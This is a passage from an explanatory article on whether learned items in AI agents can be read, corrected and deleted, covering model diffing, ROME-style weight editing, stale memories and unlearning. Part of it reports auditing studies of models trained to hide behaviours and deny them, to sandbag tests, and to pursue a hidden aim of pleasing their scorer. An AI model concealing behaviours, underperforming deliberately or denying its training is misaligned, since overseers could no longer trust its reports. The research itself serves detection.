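$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid c, x)\;\|\;p_Z(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where *c* is the chunk, *x* is the conversation so far, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the second set of predictions departs from the first.

On difficult tests with long documents, Cartridges trained by Eyuboglu and colleagues matched the quality of a model with the full text in its context, while using 38.6 times less memory. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) gives a compression range of 10 to 100 times. Cartridges are also as modular as a folder of notes, because developers can load two that were trained separately and ask questions that draw on both.

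If the mail-order company compressed a year of notes into a Cartridge, however, its clerks couldn't read it, just as they couldn't read any other activation memory. In ordinary saved activations, each set of keys and values at least belongs to a particular token of the original text. A Cartridge has far fewer positions than the text has tokens, and training can put any information in any of them. Researchers have to run experiments on a Cartridge to find out how it works. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025), a self-described preliminary investigation, does this partly by training two Cartridges from the same starting point.

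The company could keep the original notes alongside the Cartridge and read those. The notes would show what the Cartridge was made from, but could mislead readers about how it affects the model. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained Cartridges simply to predict the next token of the documents, the Cartridges memorised the text perfectly but made the model worse at answering other kinds of question. So two Cartridges made from the same text can affect the model differently, and a person who read only the text would not know which one the agent was using.

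### Reading a change in the weights

Nobody can read a learned fact, such as a client's address, by looking at a model's weights. But developers who keep a copy of the model from before an update can compare the two versions, and since 2025 researchers have become much better at describing in words what changed.

One way is to compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of material. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed both versions of a model 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two versions' activations in a middle layer. They then translated this difference into the words it most resembled, and also added an exaggerated form of it to the fine-tuned model while the model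 wrote. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the translation included words such as "culinary". With the exaggerated difference added, the same model began to write about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what the training had been for. Across 33 fine-tuned models, the agent identified the general purpose 91 per cent of the time. An agent that could only chat with the models did so 39 per cent of the time, even with ten times as many questions. The first agent described the details of the training largely correctly for 30 per cent of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1 per cent.

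Another approach is to train a model to describe changes to its own weights. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of small weight changes, each of which taught a model to bring up a particular topic when it saw a secret code. They then trained an adapter that, when attached to a changed model, makes the model name its topic. On 100 unseen changes, the answers scored about 4.8 out of 5 with the adapter, compared with about 1.2 without it.

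The method worked only for the kind of change it was trained on. An adapter trained on topics scored close to 1, the minimum, when the change consisted of news stories, although an adapter trained on news stories did well. Goel and colleagues also tried to recover the secret codes and failed in all 100 cases with each of five models. They suggest that finding what triggers a behaviour may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour. The mail-order company might therefore learn that its agent offers unrequested refunds but not which customers get them.

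Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the approach more general in *Introspection Adapters* by using larger models and much more varied training examples, and rewarding accurate descriptions over invented ones. They tested it on a blind audit, in which the auditor doesn't know what the model has learned.

The audit comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 56 models to each have one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator questions each model with the help of various tools and makes ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess is right. The investigator succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues, 53 per cent with the next-best tool, and 44 per cent with the best earlier tool that examines a model's internals. This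 scoring is generous, since a company that used the same procedure would get at least nine false leads with every correct one.

Sheshadri and colleagues found it easier to audit models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it than models that had learned it from demonstrations. An agent that learns after release learns mostly from its own past conversations, which are demonstrations, so its habits may be harder to audit.

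Auditors have almost completely failed to detect some changes. In a 2025 exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained models to underperform deliberately on tests, and none of ten methods reliably identified those models. The adapter from Shenoy and colleagues gives a weak signal on two of these models. With the adapter, 33 per cent of their answers describe some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so do 15.8 per cent of answers from models without that behaviour.

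### Broad and mixed training

Most of these results come from models with one artificial change, usually narrow. A nightly update on a company's conversations would contain thousands of small lessons, and developers would probably mix in older material to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

That precaution makes the change harder to read. When Minder and colleagues added one part of ordinary web text to ten parts of fine-tuning data, the traces in the activations became much weaker. With equal parts, their agent could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. Reduced learning doesn't fully explain this. One of the three models learned fewer of the false facts, but the other two lost much less of what they had been taught, and their traces also faded. General training on chat conversations left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues think the strong traces are a kind of overfitting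 that arises when every training example shares a theme. If so, the method works best on updates made from such uniform data, which developers have the most reason to avoid.

Models also describe themselves less well when they have learned many things. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to a model with 52 related behaviours that all served a hidden aim, which was to please the system that scored its answers. Over 100 questions, its answers disclosed 16 of the behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter, and never mentioned the aim. The adapter also brought out two behaviours less often when the model already had them before the adapter's training began, with the rates falling from 22 and 26 per cent of answers to 8 and 10 per cent. Developers who update an agent every night would have to decide how often to retrain the adapter, and from which version of the model.

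In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied models closer to those found in ordinary practice. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that people had published for all sorts of purposes, and measured how each one's answers to 1,523 safety questions differed from those of the original model. They trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories, such as violence or cybercrime. The adapters worked to some extent on models and categories they had not been trained on, and worked better when they processed the original model's activations separately from the change. The mail-order company could use such an adapter to find out that training on customer conversations had unintentionally weakened its agent's refusals. The adapter would not reveal the refund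 habit, which falls under none of the categories.

For that, the company may do better to compare what the two versions write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) does this for two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a real product whose update was broad and undocumented. A language model that compared the answers did about as well as a method based on a model's internal features. Both methods detected that the newer release used more tables, and a count confirmed that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. The mail-order company could send the same thousand customer messages to last week's agent and this week's, and count the refund offers from each. This test would reveal a wrong address for client 4471 only if one of the messages included a request for it.

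## Can one learned item be corrected?

Suppose one of the thousand messages asks about client 4471's order, and the agent plans to ship it to 18 Harbour Lane, but the client has since moved to 5 Mill Road. If the old address is in the memory store, a clerk can replace it with the new one. If the agent learned it through training, someone has to change the weights that produce it. After either correction, the agent should give the new address however a customer words the question, and should revise anything that depended on the old one, such as the delivery charge. Its answers about other clients should stay the same.

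### Editing a fact in the weights

Developers can use model editing instead of training the model on the new address. They try to replace a single fact by making a small change to the model. Many current methods build on ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

Meng and colleagues first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle". They scrambled the subject's name, which made the right answer less probable, and then restored the original activations one location at a time. Restoring a single middle-layer activation at the name's last token recovered, on average, nearly half of the lost probability.

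They concluded that these layers work like a lookup table. A vector (a list of numbers) that represents the subject goes in as the key. The layer multiplies it by a matrix *W*, and out comes a value, a vector that represents what the model knows about the subject. To change a fact, ROME takes three steps:

1. **Find the key** *k*\*. The software runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name, and averages the vectors that reach the matrix.
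2. **Find the value** *v*\*. An optimiser searches for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle stays a tower.
3. **Change the matrix** so that it returns *v*\* for *k*\*:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

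The numerator is the gap between the value the developers want and the value *W* returns now. The matrix *C* summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, based on a sample from Wikipedia. The edited matrix changes the values returned for the sampled keys less than any other matrix that returns *v*\* for *k*\*.

Multiplying the new matrix by some other key *k* shows how far that key's value moves:

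$$W'k - Wk = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The value stays put only if *k* is orthogonal (at right angles) to *C*⁻¹*k*\*. In the simplest case, *C* is the identity matrix and the condition is that *k* is orthogonal to *k*\* itself. Suppose also that *W* starts as the identity, so that every key returns itself, and that the edit should change client 4471's value from (1, 0) to (1, 2):

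| Client | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| 4472 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 2) |
| 9035 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The edit also accidentally moves client 4472's value by 60 per cent of the intended change, because the two keys overlap. Some overlap is useful, since a customer who words the question differently produces a slightly different key, which should also lead to the new address.

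With a realistic *C*, the edit damages different values. If the sampled text had contained only the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), the formula would leave the value for (1, 1) unchanged and instead shift the value for (0, 1), which is orthogonal to *k*\* but absent from the sample. Client numbers hardly ever occur in Wikipedia, so a *C* estimated from it may do little to protect the values for the company's other clients.

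### What an edit misses

ROME's edits work in one direction. After an edit that changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, the model may still omit it when asked for landmarks in Paris. The mail-order agent could likewise give client 4471's new address on Mill Road but omit her from a list of clients who live there.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested a range of editors more strictly than usual. Some earlier tests fed the model part of the right answer as it went along, which made editors look better. Ren and colleagues let each edited model write its whole answer, and another model judged the meaning. They also included SCR, a method that leaves the weights alone, stores the new facts as text and retrieves them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B,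 after a sequence of edits:

| Method | Edited facts | Same facts, reworded question | Facts that follow from an edit | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3 | 3 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, a newer weight editor | 46 | 35 | 7.6 | 8 |
| SCR, a text store | 90 | 90 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

The unedited model already got most of the unrelated questions wrong, so AlphaEdit's 8 per cent means that editing lost about half of what the model knew on those questions. The text store did far better in every column. But even with the new fact in its context, the model missed more than half of the facts that follow from it, so working out the consequences of a change is hard whether the change is in the weights or in text.

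Edits also failed in a way specific to reasoning models, which could begin with the right word and then reason their way back to the old fact. Sometimes the model invented a plausible explanation to connect the two. This would be expected if an edit changes one lookup but leaves other routes to the old fact.

A weight edit doesn't slow down later answers, whereas a text store slows each request by adding a search and extra text.

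### Thousands of edits

A company with 100,000 clients, a tenth of whom move each year, would need 10,000 edits a year. Older editing methods can't handle nearly that many. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, ten ROME edits lowered the reasoning model's average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by 2.7 points, and a hundred reduced it almost to zero.

Ren and colleagues suggest a geometric reason. A model's activations vary widely along some directions and hardly at all along others. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the widest direction has about 40 million times the spread of the narrowest. They measure the effect of an edit along direction *k* as

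$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where *c*ₖ is the shift that the edit causes, and σₖ/√*n* is the typical size of the activations in that direction over *n* samples. A shift that is negligible in a wide direction can swamp a narrow one, and repeated edits add up. Higher values of *R* went with less reliable edits for ROME and for MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts. For AlphaEdit, the link was weak enough to be chance, so the theory doesn't explain every editor. Ren and colleagues present it as a hypothesis.

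Several editors from 2026 keep working through many more edits. According to *HiEdit* (2026), most of the methods it was compared with declined sharply on general language tasks after 5,000 edits, while models edited with its own method performed close to the unedited model on most tasks after 10,000. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that adding a penalty for disturbing earlier edits kept all the editors it tested working through 10,000 edits. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), three editors held largely steady up to 30,000 edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), the newest of these evaluations, finds that models can still deteriorate after thousands of edits even with penalties of this kind. It gets better results from editors whose one-at-a-time updates are equivalent to making all the edits in a single batch.

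Many edits therefore no longer have to ruin a model. But these studies measured general ability mostly with short language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. An edited model could pass all of these tests and still be more likely to offer refunds than it was before the edits.

Undoing one old edit is also awkward. Developers can subtract its Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ from the matrix, but every later edit was calculated from a matrix that already contained the old one. Removing it therefore shifts the later edits too, unless the keys happen not to overlap.

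### Correcting a note

A clerk who corrects line 12 of a text file leaves the other lines exactly as they were. The clerk still has to decide what to do with the old line. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, distinguish three kinds of conflict between records, which in the company's case might look like this:

- Client 4471 has moved. Harbour Lane was right until last week.
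- Someone typed 81 Harbour Lane instead of 18. The record was never right.
- She lives on Mill Road but wants parcels sent to her office on weekdays. Both addresses are right.

Keeping only the newest record would handle the move but lose one of the two valid addresses. Nguyen and colleagues describe three ways for software to treat the older record: overwrite it, mark it as inactive but keep it as evidence, or keep both records as dated versions that the agent can search. Overwriting suits the typing error. After a move, the company may want the old address on file in case a parcel went there. Overwriting is also risky when software decides which records belong together, because mistaking two clients for one would destroy a good record.

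### When the agent finds the old note

If the store keeps old versions of a fact, the agent may retrieve one of them. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured this with real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Old and new statements both name the cyclist, so both match the question about equally well. On 468 such facts, an embedding search ranked an outdated version first 53 per cent of the time.

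Sorting the closest matches by date raised the share of searches that returned the current fact first from 46 to 93 per cent. But when two models answered from the top five records, the accuracy of one fell from 56 to 33 per cent because those records still included old versions of the fact.

Murshed isolated the effect of keeping old versions by comparing two stores that returned the same top record for every question. One kept the old versions and the other had overwritten them. The same model answered 33 per cent of questions correctly with the first store and 98 per cent with the second. When Murshed added the year to each record, the model reached 98 per cent with both. If the dates are reliable, a company can therefore keep old versions with almost no loss of accuracy.

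Software can overwrite or retire an old record only if it identifies that two records concern the same fact. A method that matched full names put the current fact first 97 per cent of the time, but this fell to 17 per cent when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard".

In a smaller test of memory systems on 150 facts, Murshed found several other failures. Graphiti correctly marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its standard search ignored the marks. ERASE, which Murshed rebuilt from its published description, uses a language model to revise stored facts whenever a new one arrives. With the smaller of two models, it also deleted facts about people not mentioned in the new statement, and it left no version of 13 per cent of the facts. This damage is similar to the damage to client 4472, but it occurs in a text store, and it happens because a model makes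 the edits.

Most of these failures come from searching loosely worded text. The mail-order company can avoid them for addresses by using the client number to look up each one, but lessons such as the one about refunds have no number to look up.

Dates can also mislead. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave models an outdated note and the current value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar. The largest model they tested, with 8 billion weights, never followed a plain outdated note, but it came to follow the note every time as they made it look more recent. Dating the note one day later than the calendar caused most of the shift. An agent could easily create such a note by accident, since a summary it writes today from last year's messages bears today's date. Records therefore need to show when a fact was true, separately from when it was written down. Hu and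 Ramachandran got near-perfect results with all four model sizes by settling the conflict before the model read anything.

### When another note depends on the old value

Correcting the address line does not correct what the agent has derived from it. The agent may have written "Client 4471 is close to the harbour depot, so offer same-day collection." A search for "18 Harbour Lane" won't find that sentence. As Ding and colleagues point out, an old summary can even override new evidence because it ranks higher in the search. They add that researchers have studied how to revise a record much more than how to update everything based on it.

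*STALE* (2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which new information undermines an old memory without contradicting it outright. The best model scored 55.2 per cent. Models often recognised that a memory was out of date but failed to act on the update. Questions worded as if the old memory were still true easily misled them, and they had particular trouble when a change should have invalidated a chain of other memories.

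A text store still allows a fix here that weights do not. If each derived memory links to its sources, software can list every note that drew on the old address, and the agent or a clerk can rewrite those few. Nguyen and colleagues say nobody has yet established how reliably such links work across memory systems.

### When the model prefers the old answer

Even with the right record in front of it, a model may answer from something else. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, used invented updates that often contradict common knowledge. One record gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and a later record names Thomas Kyd. The instructions told the model to trust the later record. On 74 questions of this kind, each model saw four records, in one of two combinations:

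| Model | New record and three unrelated ones | New record, old record and two unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% correct | 44.6% correct |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% correct | 87.8% correct |

In all 50 cases where adding the old record turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the old value. A trained belief may have overridden the record, but Poikarayil and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effect of prior knowledge from the effect of seeing an obsolete record. The first column suggests that prior knowledge alone was not enough, since both models accepted Thomas Kyd every time when they weren't shown the old record.

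The risk is lower still for a client's address, because a model has no trained belief about it unless someone has trained one in. But if the company had earlier trained its notes into the weights, removing the old note would not be enough, because the model might still use the old address from its weights instead of the clerk's correction.

### A model that edits its own weights

So far, weight edits have looked less precise than notes and harder to read. A November 2026 experiment gives reason to doubt that they are harder to read. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. They also gave it a programming session in which it could read and change a copy of its own weights, run the changed copy and compare the results. The software blocked ordinary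 training, so every change had to come from code that the model wrote.

The model noticed that it lost most marks by running out of space before it finished. In one session, it compared its activations on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and calculated the direction *u* that separates them. It then weakened that direction in two matrices of layer 8:

$$W' = W - 0.05\,u u^{\top} W$$

Later sessions added a check on reserved practice problems, after which the model could submit its edit or withdraw it. It withdrew in five of the first eight. Fan and colleagues tested the submitted edits on 490 problems that the model had never seen:

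| What the model changed | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weakened one direction by 5 per cent in layer 8 | 1.1 points |
| Raised a timing setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | 0.5 points (could be chance) |
| Reversed and amplified one direction in layer 63 | 4.0 points |
| Raised the same timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | 6.6 points |

The largest gain came from adjusting many layers uniformly, not from weakening a direction. That edit fits on a single line, and a person can read it and undo it by subtracting 0.5. Weight edits can therefore be readable if they are written as short programs. In Zweiger, Pari and colleagues' *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by contrast, the model writes its own training examples and ordinary training then changes the weights, so people can read the examples but not the resulting change.

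Even when we know what an edit changed, we may not know what it will do. The model's explanation for its best edit was that earlier text now fades faster in those layers, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of space did fall, from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent. But Fan and colleagues measured these edits only on mathematics. If earlier text fades faster, an agent might also lose track of what a customer said at the start of a long complaint, and the line of code doesn't show whether it would.

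A second task shows the same gap. Fan and colleagues damaged one matrix in a copy of the model, which cut its accuracy from 58.5 per cent to zero. The model found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, but it also changed 19 healthy matrices. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 33 per cent. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55 per cent. Anyone could have read in the code which matrices the model had changed, but the researchers needed an experiment to find out that most of the changes did harm. Smaller models did worse, and one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit to itself that left it unable to solve any test problems.

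None of these edits stored a new fact. To write 5 Mill Road into the weights, developers would still need something like ROME's *v*\*, a list of thousands of numbers found by an optimiser. They could accurately label the edit "new address for client 4471", but a clerk reading that label could not tell whether the edit had also changed client 4472's address.

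## Can one learned item be deleted?

Suppose client 4471 closes her account and asks the mail-order company to forget where she lives. Her request could mean three different things:

- **The record is gone.** No file, table or backup still contains the line with her address.
- **The agent no longer says it.** Nobody can get the address by asking the agent, however they word the question.
- **Nothing left implies it.** Someone who could see everything the agent has kept would not be able to work the address out.

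An agent told never to mention an address may stop saying it while the record is still there. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call this behavioural suppression and distinguish it from deletion because the information may still be recoverable.

Even removing the record can take more than a delete command. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) tested deletion in mem0, an open-source memory system. They sent it six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, then searched for memories about the secrets and deleted the matches. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three were still in the files on disk. By design, mem0 keeps a history that includes the text of deleted memories, and the file behind its search index also still held the secrets.

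### What the remaining records imply

Suppose the company does remove every copy of record D, which states the address, but keeps five others:

| Record | Text |
|---|---|
| D | Client 4471 has moved to 5 Mill Road. |
| E1 | Client 4471 lives above the Mill Road chemist. |
| E2 | The Mill Road chemist is at number 5. |
| E3 | For the flat above the chemist, ring at 5 Mill Road. |
| E4 | Clients 4471 and 9035 share a flat. |
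| E5 | Client 9035 lives at 5 Mill Road. |

None of the last five records gives away her address alone, but three pairs do: E1 with E2, E1 with E3, and E4 with E5. The company has to break every pair:

| Deleted along with D | Can someone still work out the address? |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | Yes, in three ways |
| E1 | Yes, from E4 and E5 |
| E2 and E4 | Yes, from E1 and E3 |
| E1 and E5 | No, but the company has lost client 9035's address |
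| E1 and E4 | No |

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, state the general condition. Let *D* be the set of records that disclose a secret, and let a sufficient set be a smallest group of other records that together imply it. If 𝒮 is the collection of all sufficient sets, deleting the records in *X* removes the secret when

$$D \subseteq X \quad\text{and}\quad X \cap S \neq \varnothing \;\text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

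*X* must contain every disclosure and at least one record from each sufficient set. If a clerk searches for "5 Mill Road" and deletes the results, this removes D, E3 and E5, but E1 and E2 still reveal the address. Searching for the client number and deleting the results removes D, E1 and E4, which is enough here, but only because every record about the client uses the number.

To measure how often deletion fails in this way, Zhang and colleagues wrote 456 secrets into fifteen fictional stories about work, family and friends. Each story is told through conversations spanning one to three months. On average, a secret has eight pieces of evidence, which form about sixteen sufficient sets. Deleting three well-chosen messages is usually enough to make every set incomplete, and no secret requires deleting more than five.

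The tests measured two kinds of recovery. In native recovery, the agent answers a question about the secret using its own search. In residual recovery, the same model receives every surviving record that came from the disclosure or the evidence, without searching. Before deletion, both kinds of recovery were high in most of the five memory designs.

The researchers then deleted only the disclosure and any summary based on it. In a further test, they added a guided cleanup, in which software found the twenty messages closest to the deletion request and a language model chose ten of them to delete. The table gives the percentage of secrets recovered, as a range across four models. Its first two columns of figures are for a store that keeps each message separately.

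| | Native recovery, message store | Residual recovery, message store | Residual recovery, all five designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 91–95 | 100 | 94–100 |
| Disclosure deleted | 57–60 | 96–99 | 85–99 |
| Guided cleanup as well | 8–11 | 41–46 | 39–76 |

After the cleanup, the agent with the message store could reveal only about one secret in ten, but more than four in ten could still be recovered from the remaining evidence. A company that checked the deletion by questioning its agent would miss about four fifths of the recoverable secrets.

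The cleanup missed evidence because the search looks for messages worded like the request. In one story, the user asks the agent to forget that a firm the company hired belongs to the finance chief's wife. The evidence includes a table booking for the couple's wedding anniversary, which ranked 45th in the search, and a staff list that names the husband, which ranked 141st. An unrelated booking at a hotel with a name like the firm's ranked above some of the evidence. The cleanup broke every sufficient set only when the software gave the model fifty candidates.

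In one comparison on 144 secrets, considering more candidate messages helped more than deleting more of them. Deleting ten of twenty candidates left residual recovery at 52.1 per cent. Deleting all twenty lowered it to 50.7 per cent, but deleted about ten more unrelated messages per secret. Choosing the ten from sixty candidates lowered it to 39.6 per cent and deleted one fewer unrelated message than choosing them from twenty.

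These figures don't show how often real secrets leave such a trail, because Zhang and colleagues planted the evidence. Residual recovery is also a severe test, because it gives the model the relevant records, whereas a thief would have to find them among thousands. The cleanup reused the agents' ordinary search, so software designed for erasure might do better. Following names from one record to the next could have found enough of the evidence in the story about the finance chief, but nobody has tested this as a way to delete information.

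### Telling an agent to forget

Most people would try to delete a learned item by asking the agent to forget it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such requests in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* with BEMULA, a benchmark of 50 artificial dialogues that contain 135 of them. Some requests concern a single fact, and others cover a whole category, such as medical information or everything from a certain period. Each dialogue has a control copy in which small talk replaces the requests. If a system can't recall a fact in the control copy either, it gets no credit for forgetting it.

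A system passes a request if it stops giving the information, even when asked through a role play or a guessing game, and still answers questions about unrelated facts. For most types of request, it must also be able to learn a new fact of the same kind. The test included six memory systems and a model that had the whole dialogue in its context. None passed more than 2 of the 135 requests, and most passed none.

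This is a strict standard, since one wrong answer about an unrelated fact is enough to fail. But the systems also scored only between 7.1 and 53.6 per cent on plain questions about what they should have forgotten.

In most of the memory systems, a request to forget something left the existing records unchanged. A basic retrieval system cannot delete anything, so it stored the request as another record. Other systems processed changes only offline or never edited notes after writing them. LangMem did delete items, but with one model it also removed facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address. One model with the full dialogue in its context often replied that it had no information, even about unrelated facts.

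Requests to replace a fact looked much more successful. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9 per cent of the time. But the old value was still there, and trick questions usually got the systems to reveal it.

Xie and colleagues measured what happens when an agent has to interpret a request in conversation. If a company uses ordinary software to delete the rows for client 4471, the agent cannot misunderstand the request, but the company still has to deal with anything the agent wrote using those rows.

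### Notes written from other notes

A derived memory, such as a summary, can still contain a secret after the original message is deleted. To measure how often this happens, Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets, such as the code for a new apartment door, in long conversations between two people. After each session, a small language model wrote a summary and up to eight facts. It copied the exact secret into a derived memory in 14 of the 35 cases and mentioned at least the topic in 22. A larger model, tested on more conversations, copied 60 of 71 secrets exactly.

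A company can avoid hunting for these copies by encrypting every record and destroying keys instead of text. Once a key is gone, nobody can read the record, even in an old backup. If each record has an independent key, though, destroying the key to a message leaves the summary of that message readable. Ameur and colleagues therefore made the key to each derived memory depend on the keys to its parents, the records it came from:

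$$k_s = F(K, s), \qquad k_d = H\big(k_{p_1}, \ldots, k_{p_m},\, F(K, d)\big)$$

Here *s* is an original message, *d* is a derived memory with parents *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, and *K* is a master key. *F* produces a separate key for each record, and *H* mixes its inputs so that nobody can compute the result without all of them. To forget *s*, the system replaces *K* with a version that still works for every record except *s*. Nobody can then compute the key to *s*, to a summary of *s*, or to a profile written from that summary, and the system doesn't have to find any of these records.

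For a test, an attacker received every file and all the current keys after the deletion. The table counts the secrets that leaked at least in part:

| Method of deletion | Smaller model (35 secrets) | Larger model (71 secrets) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delete command | 35 | 70 |
| Destroying the message's own key | 22 | 67 |
| Keys that depend on parents | 0 | 0 |

The zeros depend on a broad definition of a parent. Software can't detect which messages influenced a summary, so it counts everything in the model's context at the time of writing as a parent. Ameur and colleagues also tried counting only the three most similar records as parents. With the smaller model, this erased 56 records instead of 526, but the topics of three secrets leaked.

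### How far one deletion spreads

The broad definition can erase most of an agent's memory. If a derived memory comes from *n* messages, it survives only when all *n* of them do. If each message has a probability *p* of being deleted, independently of the others, the probability of losing the derived memory is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

When users delete 1 per cent of their messages, *p* is 0.01:

| Messages behind the memory | Calculation | Probability of losing it |
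|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 − 0.99⁴ | 3.9% |
| 50 | 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ | 39.5% |
| 100 | 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ | 63.4% |
| 167 | 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁷ | 81.3% |

In the experiment with the smaller model, each derived memory depended on an average of 167 messages. The average was so high because the model read earlier summaries while writing new ones, and each earlier summary depended on many messages. Deleting 1 per cent of the messages erased 74.8 per cent of the derived memories.

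This is less than the 81.3 per cent in the table because the number of messages behind each memory varies. If half of the memories each came from 34 messages and the other half each came from 300, the average would still be 167, but the losses would be 28.9 and 95.1 per cent, or 62 per cent overall. Real requests would come in clusters, as when a client deletes a whole conversation, so they would probably affect fewer memories than the formula predicts.

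The company could reduce the damage by having its agent write notes from short excerpts. When the smaller model extracted facts from four messages at a time, without seeing earlier notes, deleting 1 per cent of the messages erased 3.9 per cent of the derived memories. With whole-session summaries of the same two conversations, it erased 64.4 per cent. The short-excerpt notes also led to better answers.

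Alternatively, the agent can use the remaining messages to rewrite what it has lost. With the larger model, deletion cut the score for answers based on session summaries from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the summaries of 169 sessions took 19 minutes and brought the score back to 27.9.

Neither remedy fully suits the line about refunds and high ratings. An agent can't learn that pattern from four messages, and if it learns the pattern from a thousand conversations, the lesson will almost certainly disappear once customers have deleted 1 per cent of them. The agent would have to derive the lesson again after nearly every round of deletions, which could be useful because a person might look at it each time.

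Undoing the damage from a harmful skill can also require deleting the skills derived from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent repeatedly wrote new skills based on its earlier ones. Removing the original harmful skills restored little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well restored more, but not all of it.

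Linking derived memories to their parents would not solve the problem with the chemist and the shared flat, because those five records came from separate messages and none was derived from the message that gave the address.

### Retraining without the item

If the address is in the weights, the company can't delete a line. The most reliable method is to train the model again without the client's messages. Xu and colleagues define exact unlearning by comparison with this:

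$$U(\theta, D_f) \;\sim\; A(D \setminus D_f)$$

*A* is the training procedure, *D* the training data, *D*<sub>f</sub> the part to forget, and *U* the unlearning method, which starts from the existing weights θ. The symbol ∼ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The definition can't require identical weights, because training involves random choices and two runs on the same data give different weights.

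Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper way to get this result. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each.
2. Within each shard, add the data in slices and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' answers, for example by a vote.

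If all of a client's data is in one shard, it affects only one model. To delete it, developers restore the copy of that model saved before training reached the first slice containing her data, then retrain from there without it. With twenty equal shards, they never have to repeat more than a twentieth of the training for one deletion request.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If thirty requests fall on the twenty shards at random, the expected share of shards affected is 1 − (1 − 1/20)³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. The company could process requests in batches, but customers would wait longer. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, and running twenty large language models to answer one customer would be expensive.

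Even exact unlearning may not remove everything that implies the address. A model retrained without record D could still infer the address by combining the other five records.

### Does the knowledge come back?

Retraining a large language model is so expensive that most research looks for approximations. These adjust the existing weights to reduce a combined quantity:

$$\lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r$$

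The first term gets smaller as the model does worse on the material to forget, and the second gets larger if the model does worse on everything else. The two λs set the weight of each term. Gradient ascent, the simplest version, runs training in reverse to make the unwanted answers less likely. Another method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the activations that the material produces towards a random direction.

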